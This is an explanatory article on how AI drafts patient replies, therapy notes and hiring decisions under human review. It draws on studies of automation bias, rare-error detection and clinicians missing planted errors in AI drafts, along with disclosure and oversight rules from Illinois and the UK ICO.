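# AI in Healthcare, Therapy, Coaching and HR Workflows: Routine Use, Disclosure and Human Oversight

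## Where AI sits in clinical, therapy, coaching and hiring decisions

Clinics, therapy practices and employers use artificial intelligence for much of the writing and sorting around their decisions about people. It drafts doctors' replies to patients, explains blood tests, writes up therapy sessions, coaches employees and ranks job applicants. In many of these uses, a person still checks the output before it takes effect and is responsible for it. Researchers have studied this arrangement mostly in healthcare, and much less in therapy, coaching and hiring.

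Many of the newer tools run on large language models, which are programs trained on vast amounts of text to predict which words are likely to come next. Given an instruction and some background material, a model can produce a fluent letter, summary or answer. It produces false sentences by the same process as true ones, so errors in a draft are seldom obvious.

### The decision loop

A decision loop is a repeated sequence in which information arrives, a person or program produces a judgement, someone approves it and an action follows. When AI is involved, the loop has five steps: the input, the AI output, the human review, the action and the record. The record stays in the chart or personnel file and is often used as input for the next decision, so an error that is missed once can affect later decisions.

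The idea of automating some steps and not others predates language models. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) divided the functions a machine can take over into four classes: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out. They added that automation changes the human's work rather than simply removing part of it. This is true of draft-and-review, where AI produces a text, score or recommendation and a person approves, edits or rejects it before it takes effect. For example, a doctor who used to write replies now has to judge replies drafted by AI.

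### Four loops, step by step

Some hospitals use language models to draft replies to portal messages, the written messages that patients and clinics exchange through the electronic health record. *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* (Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues, 2025) describes the process at a Dutch academic hospital. A language model first sorts the patient's message into one of four categories: general, results, medications or paperwork. The software then builds a prompt from instructions for that category, the message itself and selected items from the chart, such as age, allergies, medication list and coming appointments. A second model writes the draft. The physician sees the message and draft together, chooses whether to start from the draft or a blank page, and cannot send the draft without reviewing it. The patient sees only what the physician sends. In Stanford's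 2023 pilot, nurses and pharmacists also worked from drafts, according to *AI assists clinicians in responding to patient messages at Stanford Medicine* (Armitage, 2024).

US law requires clinics to release lab results as soon as they are ready, and patients often see the numbers before a clinician can put them in context (*Generating Question Prompt Lists From Electronic Health Record Data*). An AI tool at Stanford drafts a plain-language interpretation of the results, which a physician reviews and edits where necessary (Armitage, 2025, *AI tool assists doctors in sharing lab results*). The patient may therefore see a table of values first and the doctor's comment later.

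The practice-software company SimplePractice sells therapists a tool that transcribes sessions as they happen. It drafts a new note from the transcript and the client's previous progress note, and the therapist must review and edit the draft before saving it. The tool keeps no audio, so a therapist who doubts a phrase can check it only against the transcript. A critic interviewed by Michigan Public (2026) warned that an error the clinician misses becomes part of the client's file and could surface years later under a subpoena.

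Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), describes automated hiring in *Here's what jobseekers need to know about automated recruitment decisions* (2026). An applicant submits a CV or answers a chatbot's questions, and the employer's system looks for certain words, skills or qualifications, then scores, ranks or filters the applicants. High scorers may go on to a hiring manager. An applicant below the threshold may be rejected before any recruiter has looked at the application. Other tools score personality tests, games or interview transcripts, according to the ICO's *Key findings*, which illustrates the pressure on employers with an example of about 10,000 people applying for 100 places. Applicants are often given only a general description of the tool or a pointer to another company's privacy policy.

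### Clerical help, drafting, recommending and acting alone

AI can play four roles in these workflows. It can do clerical work such as scheduling and billing. It can draft text that a person will send or sign. It can recommend a judgement about someone, such as a treatment plan or a job-fit score, and leave the decision to a person. Or it can act alone, so that its output takes effect without anyone's approval.

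Illinois draws similar distinctions for therapy. Its *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act* lets licensed therapists use AI for "administrative support" and for "supplementary support", which includes therapy notes. AI may generate treatment plans only if the therapist reviews and approves them, and it may not make independent therapeutic decisions or conduct therapeutic communication with clients. The therapist remains fully responsible throughout.

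In healthcare, AI rarely acts alone. Stanford Health Policy's *Ethical Obligations to Inform Patients About Use of AI Tools* presents a framework by the health-law scholar Michelle Mello and colleagues, who left out autonomous tools for that reason. In hiring, however, some systems reject applicants automatically. Coaching chatbots that answer employees directly also do so without anyone approving each answer first, though each answer may matter little.

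An AI product's role depends on how people use it, and one product can have several roles. The ICO's *Understanding how meaningful human involvement applies* describes a hiring tool that sends a pre-scripted rejection email to everyone below a pass mark and ranks the rest. Managers interview the applicants at the top of the list and reject the others without considering every application. The ICO treats both sets of rejections as automated decisions, even though the ranking is nominally a recommendation. It does not say the same about a yes-or-no question on the right to work in the UK, because a human set the rule in advance and the software makes no evaluation.

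### Where drafting shades into deciding

Both hospitals present drafting as a way to reduce administrative work. Bootsma-Robroeks and colleagues state that the Dutch tool falls outside the European rules for medical devices because it provides no clinical decision support. One argument for that view is that the physician knows the patient, reads the message and can ignore the draft.

An AI draft that explains a test result also interprets it. Shah, Nair and colleagues (2025), in *Clinician Perspectives on AI-Generated Drafts of Patient Test Result Explanations*, quote a clinician who found the stock comment "this is common for your age" unhelpful. Whether or not it helps the patient, that comment is a reassuring medical judgement. Another clinician complained that drafts skipped important laboratory values, and leaving out a value is also a judgement about what matters.

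Routine replies can also contain clinical decisions. In one exchange from the Dutch hospital, the draft had a patient recovering from norovirus wait until three weeks had passed before sending in a stool sample. The physician changed this to four weeks and added what would happen if the value came back high. If the physician had sent the draft unchanged, the software would in effect have set the date of the test. Patient Care Online (2026) reports a case where the draft's omission mattered more than its content. A 32-year-old woman on acid reflux medication wrote that she had persistent nausea. The draft contained dietary advice. Her physician instead asked whether she might be pregnant. The advice was not necessarily wrong, but the physician thought the message called for a question.

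An ambient scribe is software that records a consultation and writes the clinical note from it. The tool in *Clinician Experiences With Ambient Scribe Technology* can also fill in the assessment and plan, where a doctor records what is wrong and what to do about it. In *Clinician and simulated patient perspectives on ambient AI scribes in psychiatric consultations* (Bokhari, Nawaz and colleagues, 2026), psychiatrists in Dubai interviewed trained actors with a scribe running. When one psychiatrist asked, "could you hear any voices", the note recorded that the patient "denied auditory hallucinations". The psychiatrist liked the translation, but the researchers were more wary because the wording implies a formal check for the symptom that may not have taken place. Another note wrongly described a patient's mood as euphoric.

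A participant in the focus groups of *Patient Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* wanted to know "upfront if this is summarizing or interpreting my results," but the AI would often be doing both.

### The human in the loop and nominal review

If drafts carry judgements, much depends on the reviewer. A human in the loop is a person who must approve an AI output before it takes effect, though lawyers often use the phrase more loosely. In *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) apply it to anyone involved in a single, particular decision made together with an algorithm, whether or not that person is effective, because laws regularly place people in automated processes without making sure that they can do the job. They think lawmakers are wrong to assume that combining humans and machines must give the strengths of both, because the combination brings errors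 of its own, such as bungled handovers and reviewers without the right training. They also point out that the human may be there to correct mistakes, to preserve the dignity of the person affected, to slow things down or to be accountable. Someone who is there mainly to take the blame does not need to be good at finding errors.

Nominal review is approval given without the time, information or authority needed to find and correct errors. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* requires that a person can exercise real influence over the decision before it applies, with the authority, discretion and competence to change it. In its case study, a hiring manager sees each candidate's answers and a red, amber or green score. The manager has been trained to review everyone, but concentrates on the greens and glances at the reds before rejecting them. The ICO regards those rejections as rubber-stamped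 and, in law, solely automated. The manager reviews the greens properly, so whether review is nominal can vary between applicants even when the reviewer and the screen are the same.

Most employers the ICO spoke to for *Recruitment rewired* believed that their tools only supported decisions, but the evidence indicated that they were using them to make decisions. The report was not an audit and drew on conversations with more than 30 employers who volunteered, so it doesn't show how common this is among employers generally.

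A therapist interviewed by Michigan Public now spends about two minutes per client on notes that used to take 15 to 20. She is also a consultant for the company whose tool she uses. The figure alone doesn't show whether two minutes is enough to check a note on a session she has just held. Even a reviewer with time and authority can come to rely on a system that is usually right, a tendency known as automation bias.

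### Disclosure and consent

Disclosure means telling the affected person that AI was used, while consent means asking their permission, with a real chance to refuse. *Informed Consent for Ambient Documentation Using Generative AI in Ambulatory Care* lists disclosure as one element of consent, along with comprehension, voluntary choice and authorization. The Illinois act requires disclosure and consent as separate steps. Before AI helps with notes from a recorded or transcribed session, the client must be told in writing that AI will be used and for what purpose, and must then agree by an explicit act. Accepting general terms of use does not count as consent, and the client can revoke consent later.

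UK job applicants have a right to know about solely automated decisions, to contest them and to ask for a human review, but the ICO regards consent as an unlikely legal basis for most processing of applicants' data. These rights also depend on whether employers recognise that their decisions are automated. Many did not, so their privacy notices did not fully inform candidates. If a reviewer only clicks through a system's decisions, the employer may not consider them automated, and the applicant can end up with neither proper notice nor a meaningful human check.

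Mello and colleagues observe that doctors do not usually discuss automatic electrocardiogram readers or rule-based risk scores with patients, although both affect treatment. They ask whether the same practice should apply to AI tools.

### Three questions, and what kinds of evidence can answer them

Using AI in these decisions raises questions about whether human review catches the errors, whether the people affected are told, and who answers for the outcome when something goes wrong. Much of the research that seems to bear on the first question measures something else. In one study, licensed health professionals compared chatbot and physician answers to 195 questions from a public online forum and preferred the chatbot's in 78.6% of evaluations. *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice* points out that the questions came without a full medical history, no patients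 rated the answers, and the study did not use a working portal. Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals*, found 35 studies of AI-drafted replies, most of which used simulated or de-identified messages. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes an analysis of 146,000 conversations between patients and primary care physicians. The analysis shows how far AI answers stray from what clinicians would write, but not whether a busy clinician would have noticed.

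Logs from working systems give better evidence of how clinicians review AI drafts. They record whether a clinician started from the draft, how much of it they kept and how many seconds they took. But the log looks the same whether a draft was left unedited because it was correct or because nobody read it. To measure the miss rate, the share of erroneous outputs that a reviewer approves without correcting the error, researchers have to know which outputs are wrong. They usually do this by planting errors in an experiment, where reviewers may be more careful than in their normal work.

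Surveys can establish what people know and how they feel about it, but only 93 of the 244 clinicians who had used Stanford's test-result tool answered Shah and colleagues' questionnaire, and respondents cannot report errors they did not notice. The evidence on responsibility is mostly statutes, complaints and court filings. A lawsuit can establish that a failure happened and whom the injured person blamed, but not how often such failures occur.

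## Why checking AI output weakens as it becomes routine

Long before language models existed, psychologists studied how people supervise machines, first with pilots and later with clinicians who used decision-support software. They have described several ways people come to miss a machine's errors.

### Automation bias, complacency and anchoring

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated output instead of checking it, even when other evidence contradicts it. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of hiring decisions, quotes a definition by Mosier and colleagues that covers two kinds of mistake. In a commission error, a person follows wrong advice, as when a doctor sends an AI draft that gives the wrong date for a test. In an omission error, a person overlooks a problem because the machine did not detect it, as when a doctor doesn't think of pregnancy because a draft about nausea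 leaves it out.

*Automation bias* (Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt, 2011) reviewed 74 studies from healthcare and other fields. Most of the research found that decision-support software improved performance overall, but when the software gave wrong advice, the risk of a wrong decision rose by 26%. The review also found that workload, time pressure, task complexity, and the user's trust in the system and experience of the task influenced the bias. People also defer more when an output is hard to verify, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2026). This matters for a therapist whose note-writing tool keeps no audio, because the therapist can't check the notes against a recording.

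Automation complacency is a decline in vigilance when a system is usually right. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, concluded from earlier experiments that it occurs when other tasks compete with the automated one for people's attention. Experts showed it as well as beginners, and simple practice did not remove it. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* adds the end of a shift to the conditions under which people are least likely to catch errors. A doctor who uses a tool that is nearly always right to clear messages between appointments late in the day would meet all of these conditions.

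Automation bias concerns how much weight a person gives an output, and complacency concerns how closely the person looks at it. They are hard to tell apart, since a doctor who sends a wrong draft may have read and believed it or may have barely read it. Researchers also define them differently. *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, by Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, links automation bias to incorrect advice and complacency to missing advice, but under Mosier's definition, missing advice would also be a source of automation bias. Alberdi and colleagues (2009) object that "complacency" is often the wrong explanation, because over-reliance can come from complex decision-making under uncertainty. A reviewer who trusts a source that is usually right isn't necessarily lazy, since that trust is often reasonable.

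Anchoring means that a first suggestion pulls a person's later judgement towards it, even when they edit the suggestion. *Judgment under Uncertainty* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1974) describes an experiment in which participants watched a wheel of fortune spin and then estimated the percentage of African countries in the United Nations. The median estimate was 25% among people who saw the wheel stop at 10, and 45% among those who saw it stop at 65.

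An AI draft contains relevant information, so it should influence the reader to some extent. But it can anchor even a clinician who reads it carefully. A doctor may correct every false sentence in a draft about diet and still send a reply about diet, when starting from a blank page would have led to a different question. Records of how much a clinician edited cannot rule this out. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) contrasts clinicians who form their own hypotheses before consulting the AI with clinicians whose judgement is anchored by its output, but presents this as an untested conceptual framework.

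### Rare errors are harder to find

People are more likely to miss something they are looking for when it rarely appears. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) showed this in a laboratory study, *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*. Participants missed 7% of targets when 50% of the images contained one, 16% when 10% contained one, and 30% when 1% contained one, according to the summary in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*.

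Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 such comparisons from 29 publications. They distinguished sensitivity, which is how well someone can tell a target from other items, from the criterion, which is how much evidence the person wants before reporting a target. Rarity had no reliable effect on sensitivity, but it raised the criterion a great deal, making people readier to answer that nothing was there. The analysis found no reliable difference between novices and professionals such as radiologists and airport security officers.

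The true effect may be smaller than these studies suggest. Small studies reported the largest shifts, and fewer than half of the eligible comparisons had usable data. The shift was also larger when participants learned after each image whether they had been right, which people reviewing AI drafts rarely do. But the effect also appears in ordinary clinical work. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal screening workload over nine months. Six radiologists later read all 100 in a test where cancer was common. Radiologists missed a much higher percentage of the same cancers in normal screening than in the test. This is one reason experiments with planted errors can overstate how well reviewers catch errors in routine work.

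A reviewer who often fixes the tone of AI drafts may still miss a wrong dose, because a particular kind of error can be far rarer than errors in general. If 5% of drafts contain some error, wrong doses may make up only a small part of that 5%. Players of Airport Scanner, a phone game about searching luggage, spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time (Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*).

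All of these experiments involved searching images. Reading a letter is a different task because a false sentence can contradict something the reader already knows. The rarity of errors plausibly has a similar effect on people who check text, but these experiments did not measure the size of that effect.

### A more reliable AI can have a less watchful reviewer

These findings suggest that as an AI system improves, its remaining errors become easier to miss, because they are rarer and users have more reason to trust the system. A doctor who reviews ten drafts each working day would receive a wrong one every other day on average at a 5% error rate, but only about once a month at 0.5%. If the doctor misses that error and nobody complains, the system appears more accurate than it is.

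*Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making* (Matzen, Gastelum and colleagues, 2024) tested this idea with a mock AI. Online participants looked for a perfect letter T among similar shapes, while a blue box marked the shape the AI had supposedly picked. The researchers told them the box could be wrong. Each participant's system was right between 50% and 95% of the time.

People did better overall as the system became more accurate, but they also became worse at noticing its false alarms, even though they only had to look inside the box to see that the shape was not a T. Participants with the 95% system accepted significantly more false alarms than participants with the 50% system, who caught nearly all of them. This result is tentative because each person using the 95% system saw only two plain false alarms. A larger follow-up that varied the types of error found a trend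 in the same direction, but it was not statistically significant.

The result was clearer for targets the AI missed. When the box was absent or in the wrong place, participants found fewer than 70% of the targets at every level of AI accuracy, compared with about 74% for people in an earlier experiment without AI. Weaker participants are an unlikely explanation, because the people with the AI came from a pool of workers with a record of better data. In an AI draft, the equivalent of a missed target is an omission. A reviewer can check a false statement by looking at it, but has to search the chart or remember the patient to notice what is missing.

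In the 50% condition, participants who overestimated the system's accuracy caught fewer of its errors. Matzen and colleagues infer that these people relied on it too heavily. The causation could also run the other way, since people who miss errors will think the system made fewer than it did.

### The arithmetic of missed errors

A high miss rate doesn't by itself make AI drafting dangerous. The number of errors that reach people depends on three quantities:

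errors that reach people = number of outputs × error rate × miss rate

Suppose an AI drafts 1,000 replies to patients and 5% of them, or 50, contain an error that matters. Suppose also that doctors who write the same replies without AI make such an error 2% of the time, or in 20 replies. These figures and the three miss rates in the table are illustrative.

| Assumed miss rate | Wrong replies sent with AI drafts | Compared with 20 in unaided work |
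|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5 | 15 fewer |
| 40% | 20 | The same |
| 70% | 35 | 15 more |

The break-even miss rate is the unaided error rate divided by the AI's error rate, here 2% ÷ 5% = 40%. Draft-and-review is safer than no AI below that rate and less safe above it. If the doctors' own error rate were 6%, the AI drafts would be safer than the doctors' own work even if nobody read them, because the break-even rate would be above 100%. Judging a miss rate therefore requires knowing how often people make mistakes on their own.

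By the same formula, a better AI leads to worse results only when reviewers' miss rate grows by a larger factor than the AI's error rate shrinks. Suppose the error rate falls from 5% to 2%, a factor of 2.5, so that 20 of the 1,000 drafts are wrong instead of 50. If reviewers relax and their miss rate rises from 10% to 40%, the errors that get through increase from 5 to 8. If it rises from 40% to 70%, they decrease from 20 to 14. The danger is greatest where reviewers used to be careful, because a miss rate that is already high has little room to grow. In the letter-search experiment, the gain from better AI outweighed the loss of vigilance.

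This calculation counts a slightly misleading sentence and a dangerous dose as one error each, and it assumes that reviewers never introduce errors into correct drafts. It also holds the number of replies constant, although a clinic may send more if they become easier to write. At the same error and miss rates, 1,500 replies would contain 50% more errors than 1,000, but they would also answer more patients. Miss rates measured in experiments with clinicians can replace some of these assumptions, but a clinic would still need its own error rate for unaided work.

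### How the practice takes root and standards slip

The research discussed so far concerns individuals. Sociologists have also studied how whole organisations stop noticing a practice, a process called normalisation. Two of their theories have confusingly similar names.

*Implementing, Embedding, and Integrating Practices* (May and Finch, 2009) sets out normalization process theory, which explains how a new practice becomes an ordinary part of work. For that to happen, people have to make sense of the practice, commit to it, carry it out together and keep appraising whether it is worthwhile. In a clinic that adopts AI drafts, staff would work out what the drafts are for, agree to use them, fit them into the daily handling of messages and discuss whether they help. The same process can establish a good practice, such as hand-washing, or a bad one.

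The theory also says that a practice lasts only while people keep putting effort into it. Drafting with AI can become permanent while checking fades, because the software produces drafts regardless of how motivated people are that day, but checking them depends on continued human effort.

Vaughan (1996) developed the idea of the normalization of deviance in *The Challenger Launch Decision*, her study of the 1986 space shuttle disaster that killed seven astronauts. On earlier flights, engineers had found damage to the rubber seals in the booster rockets that the design did not allow for. They analysed it, judged the risk acceptable and flew again. Each safe return made the damage seem more normal. Vaughan argued that the people involved were mostly following their organisation's rules, and that a series of decisions that looked reasonable at the time had changed what counted as an acceptable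 risk.

Vaughan's theory, unlike May and Finch's, applies only when people depart from a safety standard. If a clinic uses AI to draft every message and its doctors read every draft in full, AI drafting has become normal and nothing has gone wrong. But if the doctors start to skim despite a rule to read drafts in full, and nothing bad happens, skimming can become the accepted way to review. We can call a quick review deviant only if we know what a proper check requires. Many workplaces may never have written that down, which makes any decline in checking hard to see.

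### Blame, and review as a justification

When an error does get through, the reviewer is held responsible. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares people in this position to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. A person with limited control over an automated system takes the blame, which protects the system's reputation. One of her cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after its autopilot disconnected and the pilots mishandled the plane. Many accounts focused on the pilots' mistakes, but automation had also left them with little practice at flying by hand in such conditions.

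In the example with a 70% miss rate, doctors would have approved all 35 wrong replies. How much blame they deserve depends on their working conditions. A doctor who had ten minutes and the full chart but did not read the draft bears more responsibility than one whose employer allowed twenty seconds per message. Elish's concept applies much better to the second doctor than to the first.

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) examined 41 such policies and found that they generally assume people can oversee algorithms effectively, while the evidence suggests that people often cannot. He argues that requiring oversight can also do harm by giving agencies and the public a false sense of security. An agency can defend a flawed algorithm by pointing to the human who has the final say, and that human then carries the responsibility for its mistakes.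 Green proposes that agencies first justify using the algorithm at all and show evidence that the planned oversight works. He wrote about governments, but a hospital or an employer could use a human reviewer to defend a flawed algorithm in the same way.

### When people do correct machines

The main reply to Green is that people fail at oversight under particular conditions, and that employers can change those conditions. Reviewers with time, information and real authority do correct machines. In the letter-search experiment, participants with an unreliable system caught nearly all of its false alarms when the evidence was plainly visible. *Check the box!* reports that making people responsible for accuracy reduced automation bias in flight simulations. Simulation participants who had learned about the bias also did better than those who had not. Parasuraman and Manzey, however, conclude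 that training and instructions cannot prevent the bias. The two positions are compatible if instruction reduces the bias without removing it, and later tests of remedies give evidence on how much it helps.

Some evidence also suggests that people do not defer to algorithms more than to human experts. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc ran three studies in which participants made decisions about schoolteachers with the help of a numeric prediction. Participants were no more likely to follow the prediction when it came from an algorithm than when it came from a human expert, and the civil servants in one study were less likely to follow the algorithm (*Automation Bias and the Principles of Judicial Review*). The studies are weaker evidence about whether people check algorithmic output well, since people may also follow human experts too readily.

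Long checking sessions don't necessarily make reviewers less accurate. *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* (2024) describes a large study of screening in clinical practice, where specialist readers set their own pace and took breaks when they chose. As a session went on, their accuracy did not fall and they raised fewer false alarms. But their only task during the session was to find something rare. Doctors, therapists and hiring managers usually review AI output alongside other work, using a tool their employer may have bought to save time. If they use the saved time for checking, they may miss fewer errors, but the tool will save them less time.

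## Experiments on clinicians who review AI output

Biro and colleagues (2025) measured how often physicians missed errors in AI drafts. They gave 20 primary care physicians 18 portal messages, each with a drafted reply, and asked them to edit the replies before "sending" them. The researchers had planted a significant error in four of the drafts.

### Planted errors in replies to patients

Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes four AI-drafted messages with errors. One had a typo in the name of a medication, and another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination. A third missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth gave generic advice about stomach viruses for a child with signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes.

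Between 13 and 15 of the 20 physicians missed each error, according to a summary by the medical reference service epocrates. Only five flagged the ketoacidosis. The average physician missed about two-thirds of the erroneous drafts, and only one corrected all four (PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*).

Seven to nine of the physicians (35% to 45%) sent each wrong draft unchanged. At least four others per draft edited the text but left the error in, so a clinic would have been wrong to treat every edited draft as checked.

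After the task, 90% of the physicians said they trusted the AI's performance and 75% thought the drafts were safe to use. All but one had sent at least one unsafe or incorrect draft, including at least 14 of the 15 who thought the drafts were safe. High user satisfaction in surveys is therefore poor evidence that review is working.

The experiment had no group working without AI, so it can't show whether the drafts made the physicians' replies worse. If physicians miss two-thirds of the AI's errors, replies will contain as many errors with AI drafts as without them when the AI errs 1.5 times as often as the physicians do, but nobody measured how often these physicians err on their own. Four errors are also too few to show which kinds are hardest to catch.

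### Edited replies that still follow the draft

An earlier experiment compared AI-assisted replies with replies doctors wrote alone, though it included no planted errors. Chen, Guevara and colleagues (2024), in *The effect of using a large language model*, had six radiation oncologists answer invented messages from cancer patients. Each oncologist first wrote 26 replies unaided, then edited drafts by the language model GPT-4 for another 26 messages. They were told to make each draft clinically acceptable to send.

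The replies the oncologists wrote alone averaged 34 words, GPT-4's drafts averaged 169, and the edited drafts averaged 160. The researchers also sorted the content of the replies into ten categories, such as telling the patient to come in or explaining how to manage a symptom at home. The content of the edited drafts did not differ significantly from that of the unedited drafts, but there was a large difference between the edited drafts and the replies the oncologists wrote alone.

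The difference affected care as well as style. Oncologists writing alone were more likely to tell patients to come in, or to say what they themselves would do next. The AI drafts contained more education and self-care advice. An earlier version of the paper, *The impact of responding to patient messages with large language model assistance* (2023), reports that the edited replies recommended urgent evaluation less often than the unaided ones, though this difference was significant in only one of two analyses.

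This apparent anchoring isn't necessarily a fault, because a draft can restore useful advice that a busy oncologist might not have time to write. Doctors also agreed with each other more when they used the drafts. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, two doctors answering the same message scored 0.10 without the drafts and 0.52 with them. The study had no independent standard for which reply was right, so it is unclear whether they agreed more because the replies were better or because they had all started from the same text.

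The oncologists judged that 11 of 156 drafts could cause severe harm if sent unedited, and one could cause death. Most of the harmful drafts were wrong about how urgent the situation was. The oncologists edited the drafts they considered harmful more heavily, which suggests they were reading them. It doesn't show that they found every harmful draft, because the same person rated and edited each one, and an oncologist who overlooked a danger would have rated the draft as safe and changed little.

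### Wrong advice about diagnoses and mammograms

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, by Qazi, Ali and colleagues, reports an experiment on 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. In the summer of 2025, each physician diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes. They could choose whether to consult ChatGPT's recommendations and conventional reference sources. For a randomly chosen half of the physicians, the researchers put deliberate errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

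Three assessors scored the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps, without knowing which group each physician was in. Physicians offered error-free advice averaged 84.9%, compared with 73.3% for those offered flawed advice. The first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases in the error-free group and 76.1% in the flawed group. About 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. Reading a wrong recommendation probably lowered scores by more than the difference between the group averages, because some physicians never looked at the advice and half of the flawed group's cases came with correct advice.

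The comparison group had correct advice from ChatGPT rather than no advice, so part of the gap may come from that help and only the rest from errors that misled the other group. Sánchez also points out that, without a group of untrained physicians, the trial can't show whether the course reduced the effect of bad advice, only that trained physicians remained vulnerable to it.

Experience partly protected radiologists from wrong AI suggestions in an experiment by Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), *Automation Bias in Mammography*. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms and assigned each a BI-RADS category, a standard classification of breast-imaging findings that helps determine the next step in care. A supposed AI system suggested a category for each mammogram. Its suggestions were all correct in the first ten cases, which let the radiologists build trust in it, but wrong in 12 of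 the remaining 40.

| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The very experienced radiologists averaged more than 15 years of practice, according to the Radiological Society of North America's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram*. When the AI suggested the wrong category, they still gave a wrong category more often than the right one. Inexperienced readers were especially likely to follow suggestions that made a mammogram look more worrying than it was, which could lead to unnecessary tests.

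Every mammogram came with a suggestion, so the experiment doesn't show how the radiologists would have done alone. Some would have misread the harder images anyway. In a smaller study described by Sánchez, ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. Of the cancers that the AI failed to mark, the median reader found 71% without AI and 39% with it. The researchers deliberately included an unusually large number of AI errors, but the result agrees with earlier laboratory findings that people search less well for what a machine has missed.

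People may respond this way to advice in general. In another experiment that Sánchez reviews, researchers gave physicians the same incorrect advice and attributed it either to an AI system or to a human expert. The physicians' accuracy fell to a similar extent in both cases. A hospital that replaced AI advice with a colleague's advice would not necessarily make its physicians' judgement more independent.

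### Mistakes doctors would have made anyway

A doctor can reach the same wrong diagnosis as an AI without having seen its suggestion. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) measured how often this happens. Thirteen family doctors in Madrid each held 20 spoken consultations with patients simulated by a language model. In 140 of the 260 consultations, chosen at random, a second AI system listened and displayed possible diagnoses, questions to ask and examinations to consider. In the other 120, the system generated suggestions that the doctor could not see.

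The visible assistant helped overall. Doctors could submit up to three diagnoses. After statistical adjustment, the correct diagnosis was among them in 74.6% of assisted consultations and 62.3% of unassisted ones. The doctor's first diagnosis was correct 57% of the time with the assistant and 47.8% without it, but that difference was not statistically significant.

The assistant's leading suggestion was wrong in 51 of the assisted consultations, and the doctor's first diagnosis matched it in 29 of these (57%). Doctors would probably have made some of these mistakes without the AI. In the unassisted consultations, where the suggestion was hidden, it was wrong in 47, and doctors independently made the same mistake in 19 of those (40%). After adjustment, seeing the wrong suggestion was associated with an increase of 17 percentage points in matching diagnoses, with an uncertainty range from a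 decrease of 2.7 points to an increase of 36.8. This is a sign of overreliance that a larger trial would have to confirm.

A similar comparison in Biro and colleagues' experiment would have shown how many physicians overlook ketoacidosis when they read only the parent's message. If most do, the AI draft caused fewer of the misses than the miss rate suggests.

Cusacovich and colleagues also found that the assistant helped most in difficult cases and may have made doctors slightly less accurate in the easiest quarter. A doctor who would have got an easy case right has little to gain from advice and can be led to change a correct answer. But the researchers classified a case as difficult if the unassisted doctors had done badly on it. If those doctors did badly by chance, the case would look difficult and the assistant would look helpful, which exaggerates the pattern.

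The overall benefit may also be smaller in practice, because the researchers chose difficult cases and did not let doctors use reference works or ask colleagues, which they might do at work. The paper's affiliations include Medsys AI, which makes the assistant.

Doctors can also fail to benefit from good advice. In a trial of GPT-4 that Sánchez reviews, 50 physicians worked through written cases. Those with access to the model had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for those without it, yet the model alone scored 92%. The trial did not measure why the physicians gained so little. They may have asked poor questions or rejected correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression. Making doctors more sceptical of every output could therefore prevent some errors while causing others.

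### A trial with real patients

All of these experiments used invented messages, written cases, simulated patients or test sets of images. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied 2,069 patients and carers at two hospitals in western China. Before seeing a specialist, two-thirds spent about three and a half minutes answering questions from a chatbot called PreA. It then produced a report for the specialist with the patient's history, one to three possible diagnoses, and suggested tests and treatments. The rest saw the specialist without using the chatbot.

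The 111 specialists spent an average of 15 seconds on each PreA report. Their consultations lasted 3.14 minutes when patients had used PreA on their own and 4.41 minutes when they had not. Specialists who trust a report and have very little time seem likely to show automation bias, so the researchers checked the specialists' notes for signs of it.

Tao and colleagues trained a program to tell whether a note came from a consultation with a PreA report, using a sample of 876 notes. The program did about as well as guessing. They also found no significant differences between notes with and without a report in the recorded history, physical examination, diagnoses, tests or treatments. They consider these results "compelling evidence" that doctors did not directly adopt the AI's content.

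The evidence is limited, partly because the specialists saw the report on the patient's phone. The researchers chose this arrangement to prevent direct copying into the notes, so a doctor who wanted to use the report's wording would have had to retype it. The trial therefore provides little evidence about systems that place a draft in the chart for the doctor to approve.

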